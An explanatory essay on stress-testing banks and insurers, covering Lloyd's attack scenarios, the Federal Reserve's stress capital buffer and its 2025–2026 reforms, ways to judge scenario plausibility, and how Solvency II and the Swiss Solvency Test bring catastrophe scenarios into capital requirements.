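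The limits could encourage this kind of exposure. An underwriter who has reached the limit around the prescribed bomb can sell the same cover 600 metres away without adding to the reported loss. A syndicate can guard against this by moving the circle across a map of its policies to find the worst location, much as it picks its two largest airlines for the collision scenario. Lloyd's could do the same for the whole market, but only with detailed data on every syndicate's policies.

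Attackers can also choose a method that doesn't match the prescribed damage zones, such as a series of smaller bombs across several cities or an armed siege. Syndicates can cover some of these possibilities in the scenarios they devise themselves, though the people who choose those scenarios may overlook the same risks as the rest of the market. For syndicates with internal models, even a very large loss in a self-devised scenario would not breach the 80% and 30% limits.

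The scenarios also have no stated frequency. In the 2026 specification, Lloyd's reserves the right to test losses "without commenting on their likelihood". This lets it examine an attack whose probability nobody can credibly estimate, but a syndicate still needs some estimate of the odds to set its premiums. Lloyd's also requires syndicates to estimate their 1-in-200 loss from non-natural catastrophes, and expects their scenario losses to be consistent with the models behind those estimates.

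## How bank stress tests turn a scenario into a capital requirement

When the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, tests large banks, it calculates their scenario losses itself, whereas each syndicate at Lloyd's calculates its own. The Fed's results help set how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

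The scenario is a severe recession with no specified cause. An attack could in principle lead to such a recession, as could a property crash. But the test measures only the harm that reaches banks through their borrowers and the financial markets, so it does not assess whether a bank could still make payments after a cyberattack.

### From unemployment to a capital ratio

The Fed first publishes a path for unemployment, asset prices, interest rates and other variables over about two years. In the 2026 scenario, completed in February (Federal Reserve, 2026), American unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%. House prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock and the default of their largest counterparty (a firm on the other side of their trades).

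The Fed says the scenarios are not forecasts. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Fed governor Michael Barr (2025) explained the Fed's rule that unemployment in a scenario must normally peak at 10% or more. This makes the shock larger in good times. Unemployment has to rise by six points if it starts at 4%, but only by three if it starts at 7%. The rule is meant to offset borrowers' tendency to look safest just before a downturn.

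The Fed then runs its own models on detailed data from each bank. The models use past experience to estimate how much banks would lose on each type of loan if the economy followed the prescribed path. They also project revenue, which offsets much of the loss. In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected more than $708bn of loan losses at 32 banks, including about $200bn on credit cards, but a fall of only 1.6 percentage points in their combined capital ratio.

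That ratio is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. The strictest version counts only the highest-quality capital, mainly shareholders' equity. The table uses an invented bank whose risk-weighted assets stay at $500bn, and it ignores tax.

| | Amount | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | $65bn | 13.0% |
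| Loan losses | −$29bn | −5.8 points |
| Trading losses | −$7bn | −1.4 points |
| Revenue after expenses | +$22.5bn | +4.5 points |
| Capital at its lowest point | $51.5bn | 10.3% |

The Fed uses the lowest ratio in any quarter, even if the bank would recover by the end of the scenario. It adds a year of planned dividends to the fall in the ratio, and the total becomes the bank's stress capital buffer unless it is below 2.5%:

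stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and [ (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio) + planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets ]

If the bank plans to pay $3.5bn in dividends, or 0.7% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 2.7% + 0.7% = 3.4%. Goldman Sachs has the same buffer in the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). Goldman must also meet the 4.5% minimum that applies to every large bank and a 3.5% surcharge for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, so its total requirement is 11.4%. With the same surcharge, the invented bank would need $57bn of capital, $8bn less than it has.

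A bank that started with 11.4% could go through the projected fall, pay the dividends and still have 8%, which covers the minimum and the surcharge. A bank that uses part of its buffer can stay open, but it faces limits on dividends, share repurchases and bonuses.

The test therefore affects even banks that pass it easily. All 32 banks tested in 2026 stayed above the 4.5% minimum, and the invented bank never came near it, but a larger projected fall would still have meant a larger buffer. The 2.5% floor weakens this link for many banks, because a somewhat harsher test would not raise the buffer of a bank whose result is well below the floor. Of the 33 banks on the Fed's list, 14 have a 2.5% buffer, two of them because they have not yet received one based on a test.

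### The 2009 test and the public money behind it

The Fed and other American regulators ran the first of these tests in early 2009, during the financial crisis. Barr, then at the Treasury, recalled that large banks could not credibly say how much they might lose on mortgages, so investors assumed the worst. The regulators tested 19 of the most important institutions against a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected, with a further severe fall in house prices. They checked the banks' data and assumptions, then published the scenario, the basic method and the results for each institution.

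Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, $75bn in total, and had six months to raise it. Nine of the ten raised it from private sources by the deadline. Bank shares recovered after the results came out in May, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

Congress had already given the Treasury $700bn, which it could use for any bank that failed the test and could not raise enough capital from investors. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, argues that this backstop was critical to the test's rigour and credibility. Regulators hesitate to publish bad news about a bank if they cannot contain the consequences, because the news could cause a run. Without the money, they would have had a reason to choose a milder scenario or withhold the results. Investors would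 have known this and given little weight to a pass.

Barr agrees that the backstop played a big part. But the government was also guaranteeing bank funding and the Fed was supporting the wider financial system, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the test. Still, most of the banks that fell short could raise private money once investors knew the size of the gap and that the backstop would cover it if they did not, which fits Judge's account.

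The Fed now publishes each bank's results without a comparable fund in place, which is easier when every bank passes, as in 2026. Judge's condition matters most when a test is likely to find large shortfalls, which is also when the public would learn most from an honest test.

### Who runs the models

European supervisors rely more on the banks' own calculations. In the EU-wide tests, banks apply their own models under common rules from the European Banking Authority, which prescribes some of the calculations. Supervisors then challenge the results. The Bank of England collects projections from the banks, then uses its own models and judgement to reach the final figures.

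| | Who projects the losses | Length of scenario | Effect on capital requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Fed, with its own models | About two years | A formula sets the buffer |
| EU-wide tests | Banks, under common rules and supervisors' challenge | Three years | Supervisors use the results as evidence |
| Bank of England | Banks first, then the Bank adjusts | Five years | Supervisors use the results as evidence |

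A bank should understand its own loans best, but it benefits from optimistic projections. A supervisor can compare many banks and treat them consistently, although one mistake in its model can distort every bank's result, as with the shared catastrophe software at Lloyd's. American banks also run the scenario through their own models, which helps supervisors check each bank's risk management. Only the Fed's projections determine the buffer.

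### Should banks see the models in advance?

The Fed's models help determine a bank's buffer, and each percentage point of buffer means $5bn of capital for the invented bank. The models' effect on capital requirements led bank trade groups to sue the Fed in December 2024. They objected that parts of the process were opaque and argued that the public should be able to comment on the models and scenarios before the Fed used them. A bank cannot easily plan around a requirement that may change sharply from year to year, or contest an error in a model it cannot inspect.

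The banks have some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. The Fed decided to recalculate Morgan Stanley's buffer after the bank asked it to reconsider, and the Fed's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) includes two adjustments consistent with that decision. The appeal shows that a bank can find problems worth correcting, though one success does not make the models arbitrary.

Barr replies that the Fed already discloses a great deal, and that releasing everything would be like handing out exam questions in advance. His main example of gaming the test is the "macro hedge", a short-term contract that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. Some banks began using these hedges in the late 2010s. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely.

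If the invented bank buys a three-month contract that would pay $4bn in the prescribed crash, its lowest projected ratio rises from 10.3% to 11.1%, its required buffer falls from 3.4% to 2.6%, and it needs $4bn less capital. If a real recession developed slowly, the contract could expire before the worst losses arrived. Renewing it would cost far more once investors saw the danger, and if the bank didn't renew, it would have neither the hedge nor the $4bn of capital.

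Supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges. The episode is weaker evidence for keeping the models secret than it appears, because banks found the tactic before the Fed proposed publishing its full models. They only needed to know that the test would involve a deep recession.

Full publication would make other tactics easier. If a model projects a 4% loss on a type of loan that would really lose 10%, a bank can move $50bn into those loans and hide $3bn of potential losses. If many banks do the same, they will all be exposed to the same error. The problem is similar to that of Brown and Cox's attacker, who reads the defender's ranking, except that the bank wants a lower capital requirement and doesn't want to cause the disaster.

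Barr also expects public comment to weaken the models gradually. Suppose a model overstates losses on one type of loan by $4bn and understates them on another by the same amount, so the total is right. Banks have a reason to report only the first mistake. If the Fed corrects it and misses the second, the total will be $4bn too low. Consultation would also slow the Fed's response to new risks. Barr compares this with the stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Those tests became formulaic and missed growing risks before the financial crisis.

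These are reasons to expect gaming, but they do not show how much to expect. The Fed can also look for mistakes that banks have no incentive to report, and so can academics and other outsiders once the models are public.

### What the Fed changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve asked for comments on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios. It also proposed to publish draft scenarios by 15 October each year. The Fed's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025) would start the test from banks' positions on 30 September, so a bank could not rearrange its balance sheet for that year's test after seeing the draft. It could still use the published models to prepare for the next year's test.

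Senator Elizabeth Warren said that banks would learn exactly how to game the tests, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency*. The Fed froze existing buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments. The 2026 results therefore did not affect requirements, so banks had much less to gain from gaming that year's test.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The Fed must invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models. *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, from the Brazilian news site TNOnline, adds that the rules set the models the Fed will use in 2027. From 2028, they base the buffer on the average of a bank's two most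 recent tests if the bank took part in both.

Averaging will make requirements steadier but slower to respond. If a bank's projected fall rises from 2.7 points one year to 4.7 the next, the average is 3.7, so only half of the increase reaches its buffer that year. The other half follows a year later only if the next result is just as bad.

The Fed expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Barr cast the dissenting vote, warning that the test would lose credibility and no longer effectively measure whether the largest banks have enough capital. The Fed has not yet set a buffer under the new rules, so there are no results to support either prediction. The trade groups got much of what they asked for, and on 3 December 2026 they told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank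 Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

Barr had proposed in 2025 that the Fed instead set buffers by regulation, high enough to keep total capital from falling, and use the stress test only to inform supervisors and investors. He argued that this would remove the legal case for consulting on the models and let the Fed change them quickly. It would also remove most of the reward for gaming the test. But a bank whose portfolio became riskier would no longer automatically face a higher requirement, so more would depend on supervisors' willingness to act.

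### One recession or several scenarios

A single scenario can miss a bank's main weakness because it cannot test opposite risks at the same time, such as falling and rising interest rates. In most recessions, central banks cut interest rates, which raises the value of bonds that banks already own. When inflation is high, central banks may raise rates, and the same bonds lose value. In 2023, central banks were raising rates quickly to fight inflation, but the Fed's main scenario had rates falling.

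The invented figures below show how far two banks' capital ratios would fall in each case.

| | Recession with falling rates | Inflation with rising rates | Average | Worse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card lender | 4 points | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| Bank with many long-term bonds | 1 point | 5 points | 3 points | 5 points |

Under the recession scenario alone, the second bank looks much safer and might have the minimum buffer. Averaging the two results makes the banks look equally risky. Using each bank's worse result shows that the second bank has the larger potential loss. Adding scenarios also makes the test harder to game, because a hedge against falling share prices in a recession may not reduce bond losses when rates rise.

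The Fed has taken some steps in this direction. While Barr was its vice chair for supervision, it ran extra scenarios that did not affect capital requirements, including one that combined high inflation with a weak economy and others in which large firms outside the banking system failed. Under the 2026 rules, banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks every year, and the Fed will count whichever causes each bank the larger loss. It still uses one main recession scenario to set the buffer. The European Central Bank's 2026 exercise had banks devise their own scenarios that would produce a loss of a given size.

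Each extra scenario takes work, and how a regulator combines the results affects how much capital banks need. It could run three to five scenarios and average the two worst results for each bank, so that one extreme result would not decide the requirement alone. If it counted only the worst result, adding a scenario could raise a bank's requirement but never lower it, so banks would have good reason to argue about whether each new scenario was plausible.

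## Judging whether a scenario is plausible

Supervisors usually want a stress scenario to be "severe but plausible". The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, uses the phrase in its current guidance but gives no number for either word. Its *Stress testing* (2026) asks only for conditions significantly worse than a baseline and severe enough to test a bank's resilience.

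Mokinski (2017), in *A severity function approach to scenario selection*, calls a scenario plausible if it has a "non-negligible probability" of happening. By that definition, anyone who calls a scenario plausible has judged its probability to be above some minimum, even if they never state it. Two people can agree that the £1bn attack on the insurer has a 0.4% chance of happening in a year and still disagree about whether it is plausible, because one ignores anything below 1% and the other ignores only what is below 0.1%. Unless they state their minimums, they may think they disagree about how likely the attack is.

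### The Lloyd's blackout scenario

One of the compulsory cyber scenarios at Lloyd's is an attack that blacks out 36 American states, with power fully restored after 21 days. Lloyd's says in its 2026 specification that extending the outage to Canada would lengthen the return period only moderately, while a longer restoration would lengthen it greatly.

Lloyd's reserves the right not to comment on how likely its scenarios are, but in this comparison it does comment on likelihood. Suppose the scenario has a return period of 200 years, the Canadian version 250 years and the version with the longer restoration 1,000 years. Then an attack that blacks out the 36 states has an 80% chance of reaching Canada too, and a 20% chance of causing damage that takes much longer to repair. Lloyd's could have a view on these conditional probabilities without knowing whether the first return period was 200 or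 2,000 years.

Engineers can investigate them too. The American and Canadian grids are connected, so a failure can spread from one to the other. A much longer restoration, though, would probably require damage to equipment that is hard to replace. But the 20% also depends on the attacker. A group that wanted a long blackout would aim for that equipment, or attack again during repairs.

The standard allows scenarios of very different sizes. In 2015, Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which hackers cut power to 15 states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without electricity (Carrier Management, 2015). The compulsory scenario covers more than twice as many states, and a reasonable person could call both plausible. Lloyd's also publishes research scenarios with explicit five-year probabilities, but says they are not meant to inform the compulsory ones.

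### Measuring plausibility from past data

Economists have long records of unemployment, interest rates and house prices, so they can measure how unusual a combination would be. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between a scenario and the average, adjusted for how the factors normally move together:

*d*(*r*) = √[ (*r* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*r* − *μ*) ]

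Here *r* is the list of values in the scenario, *μ* is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how closely each pair moves together. If there are only two factors, *x* and *y*, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and their correlation is *ρ*, the formula becomes:

*d* = √[ (*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²) ]

Let *x* be a rise in unemployment and *y* a fall in interest rates, with a correlation of 0.5 because central banks tend to cut rates in recessions. If unemployment rises by two standard deviations and rates fall by two, the point (2, 2) lies at a distance of √(4 ÷ 0.75), or 2.31. If rates instead rise by two standard deviations, the point (2, −2) lies at a distance of √(12 ÷ 0.75), or 4.0. Each factor moves equally far in both cases, but if the factors follow a normal distribution, outcomes near the first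 point are about 200 times as likely as outcomes near the second.

Changing one factor and leaving the other alone does not necessarily make a scenario more plausible. The point (2, 0), where unemployment rises sharply and rates stay at their average, also has a distance of 2.31. A two-point rise in unemployment is most plausible when rates fall by one point, which reduces the distance to 2.0.

In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) choose scenarios by setting a maximum distance, then searching all the combinations within it for the one that would cost a particular portfolio the most. Suppose a bank with many long-term bonds loses £10m for each standard deviation rise in unemployment and another £10m for each standard deviation rise in interest rates, and gains the same amounts when they fall.

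| Rise in unemployment | Change in interest rates | Distance | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fall of 2 | 2.31 | None |
| 1.15 | Rise of 1.15 | 2.31 | £23m |
| 2 | Rise of 2 | 4.0 | £40m |

A supervisor who tested this bank against the familiar recession in the first row would find nothing wrong. With a limit of 2.31, the search finds the scenario in the second row, which is just as plausible by this measure.

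The difference can be much larger in a realistic portfolio. Breuer and colleagues modelled €1m of Swiss franc loans to 100 borrowers, with an expected profit of about €16,000. In a hand-picked scenario where the economy shrank by 3%, the expected profit on loans to lower-rated borrowers fell by only about €50. The worst scenario at the same distance produced an expected loss of €98,000, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators would require. The loss came from a rise in the franc, which increased what the borrowers owed in euros. For similar loans made in euros, searching for the worst scenario made little difference.

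Breuer and colleagues' method can find combinations that have never occurred, but it removes less of the bias towards past events than they claim. They estimate the averages and covariances from historical data, and these determine which new combinations count as plausible. Their hand-picked recession was 5.42 standard deviations from the average. If growth followed a normal distribution, a fall that large would happen about once in 30 million years, yet many economies shrank by more than 3% in 2009, the year the paper appeared. The distance is therefore more reliable for comparing scenarios than for estimating how often one will happen.

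Someone must also choose the maximum distance, and the probability of exceeding a given distance depends on the number of factors. With two normally distributed factors, about 7% of outcomes lie beyond a distance of 2.31, compared with about 87% with ten factors. Breuer and colleagues still prefer to fix the distance, because fixing the probability makes the worst loss depend on how many factors the analyst happens to include. In their example, two managers study the same bond portfolio at the same 95% level, and the maximum loss calculated with 310 factors is 1.4 times the loss calculated with 150.

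Mokinski instead fixes the severity and looks for the most likely scenario that reaches it. In one example, two harmful factors usually move in opposite directions, and the first does ten times as much damage as the second. The most likely scenario therefore combines a large harmful move in the first with a smaller helpful move in the second, although an attacker has no reason to include the helpful move.

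### Why the distance fails for attacks

Nobody has enough data to estimate a covariance matrix for attacks on a power grid. With ten factors, such as the area affected, the time to restore power and the damage to phone networks, an analyst would need 45 correlations, and there have been too few large attacks to estimate even one of them well.

A longer record of ordinary failures would not solve the problem. Suppose a grid operator schedules more repair crews when it expects high demand, so demand and the number of crews on duty have a correlation of 0.5. Very high demand with very few crews, the point (2, −2), is then at a distance of 4.0, and the operator might reasonably dismiss it as a coincidence. But a group that disabled the crews' dispatch system during a heatwave would produce that combination on purpose, and might even choose it because the operator had dismissed it.

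The distance can still help judge the plausibility of conditions the attacker does not control, such as the state of the financial markets on the day of the attack, although a patient attacker can wait until conditions are bad.

### Feasibility, resources, motive and precedent

Planners can begin by asking engineers whether an attack could do what the scenario describes. For the blackout, the engineers would need to know how many power stations use the same control software, whether one intrusion could reach them all and how quickly operators could replace damaged equipment. Planners can drop an impossible attack whatever anyone thinks of the attackers, but finding that an attack is possible shows only that its probability is not zero.

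They can then estimate the people, money, time and inside access the attack would need, and compare these with what known groups have. The same group must also want to carry out the attack. A government might have the skill to black out 36 states but fear retaliation, while a terrorist group might want the blackout but lack the skill. A planner who checked for means and motive separately would find both, even though no single attacker had both.

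Motive deserves less weight than capability when planners decide which scenarios to rule out. A war could remove a government's restraint in days, and outsiders may misread what a group wants. Capabilities usually change more slowly, but AI may be speeding up that change, so planners may need to reconsider scenarios they once rejected as beyond criminals' abilities.

Precedent is the easiest of these tests to apply, but also the easiest to misuse. Hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine for several hours in 2015. This shows that such attacks can work, but it doesn't show that one could cover 36 states or take 21 days to repair. A planner who insists on a precedent for the whole event will miss new combinations of familiar methods. The September 2001 attacks, for example, combined hijackings with suicide attacks, and there had been many of each before. The Basel Committee allows scenarios without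 a historical basis when new vulnerabilities appear or when the data contain no severe crisis. The second condition nearly always holds for catastrophic attacks.

None of these tests produces a probability. They can justify rejecting an attack that nobody could carry out, and they strongly support keeping one that a known group has the means to carry out and whose parts all have precedents. Many of the worst scenarios fall between these cases, and planners have to use their judgement.

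### Vivid details and recent disasters

A scenario needs enough detail for participants to calculate its effects, but every added condition makes the event less likely. An attack that blacks out 36 states through a hacked software supplier cannot be more likely than an attack that blacks out 36 states by any means. Yet people often judge the detailed version to be more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

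In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the conjunction fallacy among 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year, averaging 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year, averaging 0.47%. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group cannot have taken its question to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each group saw only one version.

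A motive can have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. One group's list said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, while another's mentioned only the killing. On average, the first group ranked the killing with a motive slightly higher than the second ranked the killing alone. The effect was small, but attack scenarios tend to include a culprit, a grievance and a plan, and each of these details can make a story more convincing but less probable.

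The wording of a question also affects how well people answer it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% mistakenly gave a higher answer to the second question. Only 25% made this mistake when asked for numbers out of 100 men. Planners could similarly ask in how many of 10,000 imagined years an attack would happen, although this may work less well for events that nobody has ever counted.

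The opposite mistake is to reject a whole type of attack because each detailed version is improbable. Suppose there are twenty ways to cause a month-long blackout, each with a 0.05% chance in any year, and no two can happen in the same year. A planner who ignores anything below 0.1% would reject all twenty, though the chance of a month-long blackout is 1% a year. It is better to judge the broad event first and add details only to make the test workable.

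Recent events also draw attention away from other possibilities. Availability bias is the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind. McKinsey's *From scenario planning to stress testing*, an article about energy companies, lists it among the tendencies that make scenario exercises unusable. Lloyd's began its scenarios after an oil-platform explosion, a hurricane and an earthquake had all occurred within six years. That was sensible, since a disaster proves that such an event can happen and may expose a weakness nobody has yet fixed. Recent events are a weaker guide to deliberate attacks, because defenders rush to block the method that has just succeeded and the next attacker may choose another.

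### Pressure to choose a scenario that participants can pass

The insurer in the earlier example fails its test by £200m if the prescribed attack costs £1bn, but would pass if the attack cost £800m. Its managers can avoid raising £200m by persuading the supervisor that a £1bn attack is implausible, and they may sincerely believe that it is. The supervisor would find it hard to prove them wrong, because there is no agreed minimum probability and no record of such attacks.

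Banks chose mild scenarios before the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Principles for Sound Stress Testing Practices and Supervision* (2009) concluded that banks' tests had not produced losses that were large relative to their capital or their eventual losses, and that the tests should have included more severe scenarios. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on institutions stress testing* (2018) reported that many national supervisors still found scenarios not severe enough.

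These findings do not show why the scenarios were mild. Banks may have wanted to pass, or they may have relied on data from good years. Supervisors can also have reasons to be lenient, as Judge argued about regulators who have no public money ready for the banks that fail. There is also a reasonable argument against extreme scenarios. Breuer and colleagues warn that very implausible scenarios can damage the credibility of the whole exercise and leave managers with an embarrassing decision about whether to act on alarming results.

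A supervisor can limit the pressure by fixing the minimum probability, or the tests of feasibility and means, before anyone calculates a loss. People with no stake in the result can then apply them. The Basel Committee already expects banks and supervisors to explain and document why they have left an important risk out of their scenarios. If the insurer's managers had to explain leaving out the £1bn attack, they would need to say whether they thought nobody could carry it out, nobody would want to, or it was too unlikely to justify the cost.

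## Attaching probabilities to scenarios in insurance capital rules

An insurer in the European Union must hold enough capital to survive its 1-in-200-year loss, meaning that its chance of losing all of that capital over the next year is at most 0.5%. This is the central requirement of Solvency II, the capital regime that EU lawmakers adopted in 2009. An insurer can calculate the loss with its own model if its supervisor approves, but most use a standard formula. For fires and explosions, including terrorist attacks, the formula prescribes an event and treats the resulting loss as the 1-in-200-year loss.

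### The 200-metre rule

Article 132 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35, reproduced in *Fire risk sub-module* by EIOPA, the EU insurance authority, requires each insurer to find the circle with a radius of 200 metres in which it insures the greatest value of buildings, after reinsurance. The insurer then assumes that it must pay the full sum insured on all of them at once. A building only partly inside the circle counts in full. The wording dates from July 2019, according to Better Regulation's *Article 132 Fire risk sub-module*.

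The innermost zone in Lloyd's Manhattan bomb scenario has the same radius, but here each insurer centres the circle on its own largest concentration. An insurer therefore cannot lower its capital requirement by selling cover just outside a published location.

The assumption of total loss can be very cautious. In 2015, someone asked EIOPA about 2,000 homes within one such circle, insured for €110m in total. An expert had estimated the probable maximum loss at €6.6m, and the questioner wanted to use that figure. EIOPA's answer began by quoting Article 132, which bases the loss on the sum insured. Under that wording, the requirement is €110m before reinsurance, almost 17 times the expert's figure.

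Reinsuring the largest concentration lowers the requirement only until another concentration becomes the largest. Suppose the insurer also has €90m of buildings in a second circle and buys €40m of reinsurance for the first. Its net exposure in the first circle falls to €70m, so the second circle becomes the largest and the requirement falls by only €20m.

The standard formula then combines the fire requirement with those for other man-made catastrophes, such as aviation accidents. It assumes that the risks are independent, so it takes the square root of the sum of the squared requirements. A fire requirement of €110m and an aviation requirement of €40m give a total of about €117m instead of €150m. For the total to be a 1-in-200 loss, each requirement should also be a 1-in-200 loss.

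### Is the event really 1-in-200?

Article 132 gives no return period for the destruction of the circle. But including a prescribed loss in a 1-in-200 standard implies something about its probability, as *Scenario Aggregation for Solvency Regulation* (Cambou and Filipović, 2013) shows for stress tests in general. If the 1-in-200 loss is at least €110m, a loss of €110m or more must have an annual probability of at least 0.5%.

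Whether that is true depends on the rest of the insurer's portfolio. Suppose each €110m concentration has a 0.01% chance of total destruction in a year, independently of the others. An insurer with fifty of them has about a 0.5% chance of losing at least one, so €110m is a fair estimate of its 1-in-200 loss. An insurer with one such concentration and many scattered houses has a 0.01% chance of losing the concentration, or 1 in 10,000, but the rule sets the same requirement for both insurers.

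It would also treat a housing estate and a financial district alike if the sums insured were equal, although terrorists are more likely to attack the financial district. The requirement could be too low for an insurer with large concentrations in several cities, because a group could attack two of those cities on the same day.

The rule is easier to defend as a prescribed scenario than as an estimate. Insurers can find the sum insured in their contracts, supervisors can check it, and nobody has to predict which building an attacker will choose. A total loss is also the most the insurer would have to pay for those buildings. These advantages are not evidence that the loss has a 0.5% chance of happening.

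### How the Swiss method adds scenarios to a loss distribution

Switzerland has its own capital regime, the Swiss Solvency Test. Its standard model gives scenarios explicit probabilities and mixes them into the distribution of ordinary losses. The supervisor and the insurance industry began work on the model in 2003, and some large insurers tried a prototype in summer 2004, according to the actuary Thomas Luder.

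The Federal Office of Private Insurance's *Technical document on the Swiss Solvency Test* (2006) explains the method. An insurer first calculates *F*₀(*x*), the chance that its loss in a year without any scenario is no more than *x*. It then estimates the extra loss *c*ⱼ that each scenario *j* would cause, and the supervisor supplies the scenario's annual probability *p*ⱼ. The combined distribution is:

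*F*(*x*) = (1 − Σ*p*ⱼ) *F*₀(*x*) + Σ*p*ⱼ *F*₀(*x* − *c*ⱼ)

A simulation gives the same result. A computer draws an ordinary year's gain or loss at random, then separately draws either a scenario or, much more often, no scenario. It adds the two amounts and repeats this many times.

The formula assumes that at most one scenario happens in a year, which is reasonable for rare accidents but less so for attackers, who can plan two attacks together. It also assumes that a scenario shifts every possible result by the same amount. This fails if an attack makes financial markets more volatile, because the range of possible losses would then widen. The Federal Office of Private Insurance acknowledged this problem but ignored it for simplicity.

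The 2006 list gives annual probabilities of 1% for a pandemic, 0.1% for worldwide deflation, and 0.5% each for an industrial accident and a terrorist attack. The industrial scenario is an explosion at a chemical factory near a town of 20,000 people. With the document's example figures, 20 residents and 10 employees die and 230 people become disabled.

The terrorism scenario has no details of its own. An insurer picks whichever other scenario terrorists would be most likely to cause, provided its policies cover it, and uses the same loss. If the insurer picks the factory explosion, it counts that loss once as an accident and once as an attack, for a combined probability of 1%.

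### How much the probability matters

Suppose an insurer's ordinary losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 million Swiss francs. A scenario would add 300 million to those losses. The middle column of the table gives the capital the insurer would need under a 1-in-200 standard like the EU's.

The Swiss test uses a different measure, the 99% expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. The last column gives this figure without the smaller adjustments in the Swiss rules.

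| Annual probability of the scenario | 1-in-200 loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario left out | 129 | 133 |
| 0.2% | 137 | 170 |
| 0.5% | 190 | 222 |
| 1% | 300 | 300 |

Two experts who put the attack's probability at 0.2% and 1% would both call it very unlikely, but under the 1-in-200 standard the 1% estimate more than doubles the required capital. If the scenario is the factory explosion, counting it as terrorism as well as an accident moves the insurer from the third row to the fourth, which adds 110 to the 1-in-200 loss and 78 to the Swiss measure.

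The 1-in-200 loss barely reflects scenarios that are clearly rarer than 1-in-200. If the scenario has a probability of 0.2%, the 1-in-200 loss is 137 whether the scenario adds 300 or 3,000. The average of the worst 1% of years rises from 170 to 710, because it includes the size of the losses beyond the threshold. This sensitivity to the size of the loss is a strong reason to prefer the average for catastrophic attacks, although it also makes the result depend more on an estimate of an unprecedented loss.

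The average also changes more gradually. When experts raised the probability of the £1bn attack in the first example from 0.4% to 0.6%, the insurer's 1-in-200 loss jumped from £300m to £1bn. Its average loss in the worst 1% of years would rise from about £585m to about £726m. Cambou and Filipović prove more generally that small enough changes in a model's probabilities cause only small changes in expected shortfall, provided that extreme losses are not too large, but can make a threshold such as the 1-in-200 loss jump.

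### Counting the same risk twice

Cambou and Filipović object that the Swiss method penalises insurers whose models are already cautious. The formula adds the scenario as a separate risk, so a scenario that causes a loss raises the capital requirement even if the insurer's model already includes that event.

Suppose the insurer's model gives the £1bn attack a 0.4% chance, and a supervisor adds a scenario for the same attack at 0.3%. The supervisor thinks the attack is less likely than the insurer does, but the formula treats the two estimates as separate attacks. The chance of losing at least £1bn therefore becomes about 0.7%, and the 1-in-200 loss rises from £300m to £1bn.

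The Federal Office of Private Insurance told insurers to avoid double counting by adding only scenarios that their models missed. It gave two accident scenarios as examples. In one, panic in a football stadium injures people insured with many different companies, so each insurer pays only its market share of the claims. The standard model already covers such accidents, so insurers calculate the loss but do not add it. In the other, a bus crashes on a company outing and all 50 passengers have the same insurer. The model doesn't cover that concentration, so the scenario counts towards capital.

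Cambou and Filipović propose adjusting the model's probabilities instead. The supervisor sets a minimum probability for each scenario, and the insurer changes its model as little as possible to meet these minimums. A minimum of 0.3% for the £1bn attack would change nothing, because the model already assigns it 0.4%. With a minimum of 0.6%, the insurer would raise the attack's probability to 0.6% and slightly reduce the probabilities of all other outcomes.

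This removes the penalty for caution, but it works only for events that already have a probability above zero in the model, because it adjusts existing probabilities. The Swiss formula can also include events with zero probability in the model, so it is more useful for attacks that the modellers never considered.

### Scenarios in the Swiss rules today

FINMA, which took over insurance supervision in 2009, can still require the mixing method. Under the current version of the Swiss Federal Council's insurance ordinance (2006), scenarios that an insurer's model does not adequately represent must count towards its required capital. FINMA decides whether to mix them into the loss distribution, have the insurer change its model or add a fixed amount of capital. In a circular, FINMA (2024) calls the mixing method "aggregation of scenarios" and says it will, where possible, give an insurer six months'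 notice before the insurer must use it.

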